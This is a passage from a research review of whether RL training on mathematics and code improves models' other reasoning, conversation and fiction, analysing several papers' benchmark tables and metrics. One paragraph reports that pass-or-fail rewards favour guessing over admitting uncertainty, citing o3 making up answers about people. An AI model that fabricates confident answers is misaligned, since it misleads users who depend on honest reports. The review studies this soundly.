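No other distribution that always gives a correct answer is closer to the original by this measure. The shift is 2 bits for a problem the model originally got right a quarter of the time, and about 10 bits for one it got right once in a thousand attempts. A few bits can therefore produce a large gain on a task the model already solves some of the time.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy experiment to test whether forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. They trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Calling a 4 an 8 counted as correct, so many solutions were equally good. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the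 language models it accounted for 71%. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning with the set of correct labels closest to the network's original answers, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. So a small change in behaviour protects old skills, whether it comes from RL or another method.

They also compared RL with a variant that learns only from the model's correct answers. On science questions, both caused about the same small amount of forgetting. This supports the on-policy explanation over the rival explanation that RL preserves skills because the model also learns from its mistakes.

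Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL changes only a small part of a network's weights, which would leave the rest free to support other skills. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity in their own runs to the limited precision of the usual number format, which rounded away many small updates. When they repeated the training with more precise numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the model performed identically. The updates were not low-rank either, meaning they were not confined to a few directions in the network. In the toy experiment, the change in behaviour predicted forgetting much better than the size of the weight changes did.

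Real RL falls short of the ideal in the calculation with discarded answers. If training removed only the wrong answers and kept the correct ones in their old proportions, pass@256 could not fall on the training problems. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, it fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. Training draws only a few answers per problem, so a rare correct method may never appear, and updates for one problem also affect the others. In a separate test, adding an explicit KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. A model can therefore stay close to its original behaviour on average and still lose rare solutions.

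*RL's Razor* gives a reason to doubt that other skills fall, but no reason to expect them to rise. A writing score that stays the same counts as "flat" in the table. Shenfeld and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the relation holds at frontier scale. Long runs could move a model far in many small steps, and none of their six benchmarks tests extended writing or negotiation.

### Rewards for general problem-solving

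RL might improve a model broadly because general habits, such as planning ahead and catching one's own mistakes, raise the reward in mathematics, programming and many simulated office tasks. If a developer trains on 50 kinds of task, RL can reinforce these habits in all 50, but it can reinforce a trick for one type of geometry problem in only one. The habits might also take few bits of information from the reward to strengthen, since base models already show them occasionally. If this argument is right, RL on code should also improve writing, though probably by less than it improves coding, because planning helps with an essay but doesn't teach a model to write good dialogue.

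However, a pass-or-fail reward is the same whether a correct answer came from a general method or a shortcut. Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 90% of its attempts, with a 20% success rate, and a general method in 1%, with an 80% success rate. The shortcut will produce more than 22 times as many correct answers as the general method. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, the general method will appear on only about 8% of problems. Training may make the shortcut reliable before the general method has been rewarded often enough to spread. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes the same division among researchers, some of whom think RLVR only brings out traces of reasoning left by pre-training, while others think it can combine existing skills into new ones.

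Training on a wider range of tasks should favour the general method, because a shortcut that works in one environment usually fails in the next. Epoch AI observes that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL beyond mathematics and code. This could strengthen habits that also help on tasks the model wasn't trained on, or it could teach the model each new occupation separately, as in the "contingent" world described earlier.

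## Controlled experiments: how far training on mathematics and code improves other reasoning

The theoretical arguments don't settle whether RL on mathematics or code raises a model's other skills, lowers them or leaves them unchanged. Researchers have tested this on open models, mostly in other subjects that require reasoning, such as science, planning, medicine and law, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group reports that RL on mathematics improves almost everything else, while another reports that it makes models slightly worse outside the subject they were trained on. The conclusions differ more than the scores do because each group averages its scores differently.

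### The same mathematics problems, taught in two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. They trained some copies with SFT and one with RL, all on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions with long chains of thought, the researchers discarded those with wrong final answers, and the 14B model learned to imitate the rest. For RL, the reward depended only on the final answer.

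The RL algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which most of the experiments below also use. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case, and the algorithm rates each answer against the others:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where R is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets A ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one A ≈ −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

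| Test | Subject | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
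| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | Telling facts from fabrications | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

RL on mathematics raised the score on all 12 tests. SFT improved the model's mathematics nearly as much, except on olympiad problems, but lowered its scores in programming, healthcare and all four tests in the last group, which Huan and colleagues call "non-reasoning". In one example, they asked each model to repeat a request for a resignation email and then write the email. The RL model did both, but the SFT model went back and forth over what the instruction meant, produced 3,120 tokens of repetition and never wrote the email.

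Even so, these scores probably exaggerate how much ability the SFT model lost. Guessing would score far higher than 2.3% at telling facts from fabrications, so the model must usually have failed to answer in the form the scoring program expected. Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen3-14B shows a similar drop when its optional long reasoning is switched on. It scored 44.1% on CoQA, 90.5% on IFEval and 70.7% on HaluEval with reasoning off, but 2.6%, 42.9% and 5.5% with it on. The weights were the same in both tests, so forgetting can't explain the drop. Long reasoning isn't the only cause of low scores, though, because another SFT model that imitated solutions without it did about as badly on IFEval and HaluEval.

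The SFT and RL runs differed in learning rate as well as in the source of the answers. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT. Researchers often use a lower rate for RL, so this may be a fair comparison of common practice, but part of the difference in results could come from the size of the updates.

### The Transferability Index and low starting scores

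Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number. They express each change as a share of the starting score and average these relative gains within each group of tests. The Transferability Index is then

TI = 100 × (mean relative gain on the other tests) / (mean relative gain in mathematics).

An index of 100 would mean that the other tests improved by as large a percentage as mathematics did, and a negative one that they got worse. For the RL model, the relative gains in mathematics were 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, an average of 1.76. On the non-reasoning tests they were 1.82 for CoQA, 0.09 for MC-TACO, 0.01 for IFEval and 0.14 for HaluEval, an average of 0.52. Before rounding, these averages give

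TI = 100 × 0.516 / 1.759 ≈ 29.3,

which matches the published value.

About 88% of that index comes from CoQA. The RL model's CoQA score rose 18.2 points from a starting score of 10, which counts as a 182% gain. The same rise from 60 would have counted as 30%. Without CoQA, the index drops from 29.3 to 4.6.

The index for the other reasoning tests depends just as heavily on ACPBench, which accounts for 87% of the relative gain. The starting model scored 10.7% on these multiple-choice questions, below what guessing would score with four or five options, so it probably failed to give readable answers. After training, the RL and SFT models scored between 65% and 70%, and Alibaba's finished model scored 64.3% with reasoning off. All of them may simply have learned to answer in the required form. Without ACPBench, the RL model's index for other reasoning is about 15.

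The paper's summary figures also contain mistakes. The RL model's four scores in this group average 51.0, but the paper prints 60.0. The scores in the table give an index of 83.9 for the RL model and 85.7 for the SFT model, but the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. By the paper's formula, SFT therefore transferred slightly better than RL to other reasoning, even though it lowered two of the four scores. Without ACPBench, the SFT model's index falls to about zero, and RL transfers better.

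The index can also be high because a model learned little mathematics. The SFT model that imitated solutions without long reasoning has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, by far the highest of the three. Its gain on ACPBench was similar to the others', but the index divides that gain by the model's gain in mathematics, which was very small.

The gains are steadier when measured in percentage points. RL raised mathematics scores by 26 points on average, but raised scores on the reasoning tests other than ACPBench by only 9.5 and on the non-reasoning tests other than CoQA by only 4.

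### Released models trained by RL and by SFT

Before this experiment, Huan and colleagues had evaluated more than 20 open models that other groups had trained for reasoning. Their published comparison includes nine SFT and six RL models. The index for non-reasoning tests is negative for all the SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. For other reasoning, it is positive for eight of the nine SFT models and all the RL models.

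However, all six RL models started from purely pre-trained models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, so those seven had more of that ability to lose. OpenThinker2-7B, for example, fell from 80.0% to 47.7% on IFEval. The pre-trained model it was built from scores 47.4%, so SFT on reasoning roughly cancelled the gain from its earlier instruction training. An RL model built directly on that pre-trained model had no such gain to lose, and it went from 47.4% to 48.4%.

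In one pair of the larger models, RL and SFT give nearly the same results. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by RL, has indices of 15.8 for other reasoning and −6.8 for non-reasoning tests. LIMO-32B, trained by SFT, has 16.8 and −6.7. The RL model dropped from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval, so RL on mathematics can harm instruction-following. LIMO-32B learned from only 817 worked solutions, which may explain why it lost so little on non-reasoning tests.

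The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* now attributes transfer mainly to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own answers, rather than to RL itself. On-policy training can be done with either RL or supervised learning. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion about forgetting.

Other comparisons of the two methods find a smaller advantage for RL. According to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), RL on mathematics harms other skills less than SFT does but brings only limited gains outside mathematics. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tests models that also process images, finds neither method clearly better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduces the weak transfer from SFT on mathematics with short training but gets a different result with longer training.

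### Gains in one domain and losses in others

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about RL. They compared 18 open RL models with their starting versions on 16 benchmarks. These covered mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in other domains.

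A few extreme cases strongly affect those averages. The median model gained 1.7 points in its own domain and lost 2.5 outside it. Eight of the 18 got worse in the domain they had trained on. Absolute Zero Reasoner, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, gained the most in its own domain, 30 points, but lost 23 points outside code. Its starting version solved only 0.5% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while the 3-billion-parameter version from the same family solved 67.3%. The larger model is very unlikely to have been that much worse at programming, so much of its gain must come from learning to produce code that the test could run.

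Differences between released versions of a model also reflect everything else that changed between them. Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used GRPO to train one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 code problems, and a third on 40,000 problems in knowledge-intensive subjects. The table gives the change in points, as a simple average over the tests in each domain.

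| Trained on | 4 mathematics tests | 7 coding tests | 5 knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Hu and colleagues report that training on mathematics raised the model's average score by 3.13 points in mathematics and lowered it by 1.81 points in other subjects. These averages give more weight to tests with more problems. Weighting the 12 tests outside mathematics equally gives a gain of about half a point instead. Both methods are defensible, but the model improved on eight of the 12 tests, and much of the weighted loss comes from one finance benchmark, where its score fell from 52.0% to 44.7%.

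The code run had mixed results even on code benchmarks. Its score rose from 11.2% to 25.3% on BigCodeBench but fell from 65.2% to 53.0% on HumanEval. Hu and colleagues found that the losses outside the trained domain were statistically significant for the mathematics and code runs. Their test accounts for chance in which questions a benchmark contains, but not for chance in training, and they trained only one model per domain in this setting.

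### Structured and unstructured reasoning

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the tasks. They call mathematics and code "structured" because a solution follows definite logical steps and uses exact notation. They call questions in law, medicine and finance "unstructured" because these may depend on conflicting evidence, loosely connected statements or missing information. In the 18 released models, RL on mathematics or code raised scores by an average of 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lowered them by 0.27 on knowledge tests.

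To measure the difference in structure, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 problems and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, calculating or checking. They compared how often each kind of step appeared using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks. The low value for mathematics and code fits the result that RL on mathematics helped with code. It doesn't explain why RL on code lowered the average in mathematics, because the divergence is the same in both directions.

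Hu and colleagues also report transfer from unstructured to structured tasks. Released models with RL on knowledge-intensive subjects gained an average of 21.40 points in mathematics, which they take as a sign that unstructured reasoning contains the ingredients of structured reasoning. The scores of individual models don't support this well. The two models with RL on finance got worse on most mathematics tests. The large gains came from Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, which rose from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME 2024. RL on following instructions supposedly caused this rise, but other training between the two versions is a more likely cause.

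The controlled run is better evidence, and it shows a much smaller effect. The copy with RL on knowledge-intensive problems improved on all four mathematics tests, by between 0.5 and 4.4 points, but got worse on four of the five knowledge tests, although its reward during training rose by 71%. RL on a broad collection of subjects evidently taught it to answer questions like those in the collection, but didn't help it on other exams for lawyers or doctors. Mathematics tests resemble one another more closely, which may be why practice on one set of mathematics problems carries over to another.

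### Mathematics, code and puzzles in combination

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, separately and together. The puzzles included "knights and knaves", where some characters always tell the truth and others always lie.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
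| No RL | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |

RL on mathematics improved puzzle scores, and RL on puzzles improved mathematics scores. RL on mathematics alone lowered the coding average by 3.2 points, and RL on mathematics and puzzles together lowered it by 22.6. Adding code to the mixture prevented this drop. The model trained on all three subjects had the best overall average, 56.6, and a coding score of about 74, but it did worse on puzzles than the model trained only on puzzles.

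The damage to coding also depended on which mathematics problems the model was trained on. Li and colleagues used competition problems and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. RL on Countdown alone cut the coding average from 67.5 to 29.6. RL on competition problems alone raised the model's score on HumanEval from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered its score on MBPP from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both benchmarks test the writing of short Python functions, so it's hard to say whether the model became better or worse at programming.

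The wording around each question probably accounts for much of this. In a separate test, Li and colleagues took the model they had trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles and changed only the template, the fixed text that introduces a question and tells the model how to present its answer. Its score on MBPP, a coding benchmark, was 3.0% with a blank template, 51.8% with the one used in training and 64.4% with the Qwen developers' own. The model had scored 64.8% before training, so the 13-point drop in the main measurement almost disappears with the Qwen template.

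When the model had already learned to follow instructions, RL on code improved its scores on four of the five mathematics and puzzle tests. The pre-trained version got worse on four of the five and improved only on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where its score rose from 0.3% to 31.2%. The instruction-following version had scored 31.5% on ZebraLogic before any RL and gained only 0.6 points. Most of the pre-trained version's gain therefore looks like learning to answer puzzle questions in the right form, which the instruction-following version could already do.

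Training on puzzles can improve a model's mathematics well beyond the school level. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles, first by SFT and then by RL. The share of very hard competition problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. But ordinary RL also made the model less likely to propose hypotheses or backtrack, and they had to modify the training to restore those habits. The gain came from the full training process, including SFT, which supplied many of the reasoning patterns.

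### Long answers and short answers

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of teaching a model mathematics. DeepSeekMath, a coding model given further pre-training on mathematical text, scored higher than the original coding model on six of eight tests of general reasoning. SFT on short solutions lowered scores on six of the eight, whether the solutions were in words or in code.

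SFT on long solutions had the opposite effect. LIMO, a model trained on 817 long mathematical solutions, improved on all six general tests that Zhou and colleagues gave it, although none of its training examples came from those subjects. It rose from 65.4% to 73.1% on LogiQA, a test of logical reading, and from 26.4% to 44.5% on ZebraLogic. It had learned to write longer answers on all the tests, and its average LogiQA answer grew from 414 tokens to 2,303.

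A second experiment suggests that the length of the solutions is the cause. Zhou and colleagues took the training data of a similar model, s1.1, and had GPT-4o shorten the solutions to about 419 tokens each, leaving the questions unchanged. The model trained on this data did worse than the starting model on five of the six general tests. On CRUX, where a model must predict what a piece of code will output, it scored 52.1%, compared with 69.3% for the starting model. The original s1.1, trained on the longer solutions, scored 65.9%, which is also below the starting model.

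This result fits the argument about general habits, since a model that has learned to check its steps in mathematics can do the same with a logic question. But the model gains from acquiring the habit only once, though more training on mathematics may make the habit more reliable. The habit is also a poor fit for tests that expect a short, direct reply, and the SFT models in the study by Huan and colleagues did worst on those tests.

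Zhou and colleagues tested existing models trained with RL on mathematics problems. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 54.8% to 63.9% on LogiQA and from 79.8% to 91.4% on HumanEval, but stayed at 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. A 7-billion-parameter version gained 11.6 points on GPQA Diamond but changed by a point or less on LogiQA, HumanEval and a test of school science. Longer answers can't explain all of these gains, since the larger model's answers hardly got longer on LogiQA and got shorter on HumanEval.

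### Why the results differ

How far RL improves other reasoning depends heavily on the starting model. Most of the RL gains that Huan and colleagues report come from purely pre-trained models, which often don't answer questions in the expected format and haven't yet learned to reason at length. Almost any RL can teach both skills. Hu and colleagues mostly chose models that could already follow instructions, and their own experiment started from one that already wrote long chains of thought. That model had fewer general skills left to learn, so the changes from training were more specific to the subject.

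The same training can raise one starting model's scores outside mathematics and lower another's. Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics run with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 outside it. They stress that the gap between these gains, roughly 5 points, is about the same as for their main model. But the main model lost points outside mathematics, and that difference matters more to anyone asking whether other skills rise or fall. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that after RL on identical mathematics data, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 shifted in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

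Answer format affects nearly every comparison. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a large gain on MATH-500 for models not trained on any of its problems. The starting model had scored only 13%, largely because its answers didn't follow the required template, so part of the gain came from a change in format. Researchers can reduce this problem by first teaching the starting model the format of each test, or by grading answers in any format. Without one of these steps, a gain of 50 points from a starting score near zero is poor evidence of transfer.

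Longer training seems to widen the gap between subjects. Hu and colleagues extended their mathematics run and tested the model every 100 steps.

| Training steps | Change in mathematics | Change outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| 600 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| 1,200 | +4.7 | −1.5 |

Most of the gain in mathematics came in the first 600 steps, about one pass through the data, while the small losses elsewhere kept growing. The results are noisy. The main run, almost the same length as the 600-step version, gained 3.1 points and lost 1.8. Still, the trend fits the idea that the model learns general habits early and that later training mostly teaches the subject itself.

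A study's average result on "other tasks" also depends mostly on the mix of tasks the researchers chose. RL on mathematics can help a model reason through a medical question, but it can't supply a fact about a drug that the model never learned. The largest reliable gains in these experiments are on science questions, logic puzzles and some coding tests, where careful reasoning often leads to the answer. Results on healthcare, law and finance range from a small gain to a moderate loss.

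The evidence on the effect of model size is the weakest. Hu and colleagues conclude from four families of released models that larger models don't generalise better. In some of these families, the larger and smaller versions also have different starting models. Outside code, the scores of the three sizes of Absolute Zero Reasoner changed by +2.6, −23.3 and +24.3 points, in order of size. These results are too irregular to show an effect of size in either direction.

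### From small open models to frontier training

Developers of frontier models train them on many kinds of task, and these experiments give some reason to think that this limits the losses. Li and colleagues found that adding code to the training mixture protected coding scores. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) starts with RL on mathematics to build general reasoning skills, then continues with RL on a mixture that includes science, code, logic and tables. Both stages were necessary for the full gains, so training on mathematics alone did not teach the model everything it could learn about the other subjects. Mixing tasks does not always prevent losses, however. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 problems divided equally between their three domains, it gained 1.9 points in code but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 on knowledge tests.

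These experiments are also much smaller than frontier training runs. The controlled RL runs by Huan, Hu, Li and their colleagues used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. By Ord's estimate, GPT-4 was already about 70 times larger than the biggest of these. Hu and colleagues trained on eight chips, and Huan and colleagues stopped after 140 updates. If models learn general habits early in training, a frontier run lasting many times longer could use most of its compute on gains that don't carry over to other subjects. It could equally produce general methods that a small model never would, which these experiments could not detect.

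These three studies also trained models to answer one question at a time. Much of the RL on frontier models uses long tasks with software tools, where the model has to keep track of a plan, notice failures and recover from them. Those skills might transfer from programming to office work more readily than equation-solving transfers to legal questions. A multiple-choice planning test such as ACPBench provides little evidence of whether they do.

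Finally, the researchers usually tested a model immediately after training it on mathematics or code. A commercial developer would then train it for conversation and instruction-following, which could reverse a drop on a test like IFEval before release. Zhou and colleagues tried to imitate this for some of their SFT models by mixing in general conversation data, but the models trained on short mathematical solutions still did worse on most of the general reasoning tests.

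## Controlled experiments: whether training on verifiable tasks improves writing and conversation

No program can grade a short story or a piece of advice, so experiments on open-ended tasks need a judge, usually another language model, to compare answers. Yin and colleagues used such judges to measure how much RL on mathematics improves conversation, and whether RL on conversation improves mathematics.

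### One recipe with different prompts and rewards

The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a purely pre-trained model with 4 billion parameters, and trained copies of it, each on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes. Each run took about three hours on eight chips. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), or chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a checker, as in RLVR, or a reward model. Only the reward model could score chat requests, because they have no reference answer.

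Two benchmarks measured conversational ability. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the share of wins, corrected for response length. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, but it has 500 prompts and compares responses with those of an early version of GPT-4.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
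|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

RL on mathematics with a checker substantially raised both conversation scores, but the gains were only 45% as large on AlpacaEval, and 71% as large on Arena-Hard, as those from RL on chat prompts with a reward model. All five runs ended with similar scores in mathematics and code.

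Both the prompts and the reward affected conversational performance. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval for mathematics prompts and 12.7 for web questions, probably because correct explanations of an economics question can vary much more in quality than correct solutions to a competition problem. When the same reward model was used throughout, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.3 to 47.8 to 61.2 as the prompts became more open-ended.

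More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. The model trained on mathematics with a checker scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes through the data, and ten more passes added less than 3 points. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

The transfer from chat to mathematics is more surprising, because only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The chat run scored 0.6 points lower than the mathematics run on MATH500 and 2.6 points lower on the harder AIME problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may itself recognise sound reasoning. Another possibility is that the base model already had most of the ability and RL of almost any kind made it more reliable. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts fits that explanation. It scored 76.4 on MATH500 and 83.5 on HumanEval, close to the full run's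 scores, but only 34.8 on AlpacaEval.

### Learning to answer at all

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and may not stop once it has answered the question. The share of the Qwen model's Arena-Hard responses that reached the 4,096-token limit fell from 25.6% before RL to 3.2% after RL on mathematics with a checker. Judges presumably mark down replies that run on, so part of the gain in conversation probably comes from learning to answer and then stop.

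Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and most of the transfer disappeared. RL on mathematics with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. These gains may be noise, since two Qwen runs with different random seeds but otherwise identical setups differed by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval. RL on chat prompts with a reward model still raised the Llama model's scores to 35.1 and 45.9. RL on mathematics also improved coding less, raising the HumanEval score by about 2 points for the Llama model compared with 24 for the Qwen model.

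For a model that can already hold a conversation, RL on mathematics therefore seems to improve conversation little, if at all. Huan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the large gains were mostly on tests where the starting model could barely give a readable answer. But the model in the Llama run learned little mathematics, improving from 43.6 to only 46.8 on MATH500, so we can't tell from this run how a large gain in mathematics would affect conversation.

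### What the conversation scores leave out

The scores depend heavily on the judge. Qwen2-72B-Instruct produced the main scores. When Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudged three of the runs, the chat run's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and its lead over the two checker runs shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13. Gemini did not judge the untrained model, so the size of the improvement over that model is based on Qwen's scores alone. The chat run also had an advantage, because its reward model and the judges probably score many of the same qualities highly. Length and formatting explain little of its lead, since after a statistical correction for both, it still won 77.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 62.8% for the mathematics run.

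The score of 61.2 may be partly due to chance. The same run had scored 45.1 after ten passes, and repeating it with two smaller reward models gave 54.0 and 53.5. All of these scores are well above the 35.1 of the best run with a checker, so the asymmetry holds even if its exact size is uncertain.

Some harms would be hard to see in a win rate. The blog post *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* points out that a pass-or-fail reward scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model that is 10% sure of an answer gets an average reward of 0.1 for guessing and zero for admitting doubt, so training favours guessing. The post cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. However, the two models differ in many ways besides the amount of RL.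 The post presents its wider claim, that heavy RLVR erodes open-ended thinking, as a hypothesis to test.

The chat prompts used in training also had little to do with literature. About 13% concerned arts, literature and entertainment, and most of the rest were requests for help with subjects such as technology, business and travel. A model can learn from such prompts to give a well-organised answer about hotels without learning to write dialogue.

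### Mixed and sequential training

Developers can train a model on both mathematics and chat. Yin and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on half of each, and on one after the other.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half and half, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
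| Half and half, checker for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with checker, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics with checker | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Both half-and-half runs kept the gains in mathematics and most of the gain on Arena-Hard. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave the best mathematics scores, though the sequential runs had twice as much training in total. The training recipe therefore largely determines how far conversation lags behind mathematics, at least for a small model.

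Only the last row shows clear harm. After chat training, a second stage of RL on mathematics with a checker lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, while the Arena-Hard score barely changed. When the second stage used web questions instead, the AlpacaEval score fell by less than a point. A narrow second stage can apparently undo some of what a model learned about conversation, and broader questions seem to prevent most of the loss.

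### Variety and quality in fiction

Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release a copy from every stage of training, allows a cleaner test for fiction. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 of these copies. Some had gone straight from pre-training to RL, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction-following or general tasks. Others, called Think and Instruct, had gone through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RL. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

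A judge model compared their stories with the base model's. The RL-only versions won about 50% of the time, so RL without any reward for writing made the stories neither better nor worse. Think and Instruct won more than 97% of the time. Although RL alone didn't improve stories here, Yin and colleagues found that RL on mathematics greatly improved conversation. Writing a story is close to continuing a text, which a base model already does, so it may have less to learn about how to respond than it does in conversation.

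Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much a model's stories differ from one another. They generated 16 stories for each prompt, put the similarity of every pair into a 16 × 16 table, divided the table by 16, and computed

V = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ ),

where the λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues. V is the effective number of different stories. It is 1 if all 16 are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. If they form two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, two eigenvalues are ½, the rest are zero and V is 2.

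The base model's stories scored 6.9 on this measure, while those of Think and Instruct scored about 2.6. The judge rated the Think and Instruct stories much better than the base model's, but they were also much more alike. The RL-only versions kept nearly all of the variety, so the loss must come mostly from other stages. Averages over all 15 tasks in the study, based on a simpler measure of how far apart the answers are in meaning, show the same pattern.

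| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. During SFT, Think learned from the worked answers of only two other models, which may explain its steep early loss of variety. The type of reward also affected how much variety remained. Averaged over all tasks, RL on code alone kept 88% of the variety, and RL on instruction-following kept 99%.

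In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut published stories short and had four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. For stories from *The New Yorker*, about 20% of the sentences in the human endings expressed conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the final one. Style varied six times as much across the base model's continuations as across the human ones. This ratio fell to 0.84 after SFT, 0.49 after DPO and 0.52 after RLVR, so RLVR added almost nothing to the flattening. Some of the early loss was arguably an improvement, since the base model was far more erratic than the human writers, but training went on to reduce both conflict and stylistic variation below the human level.

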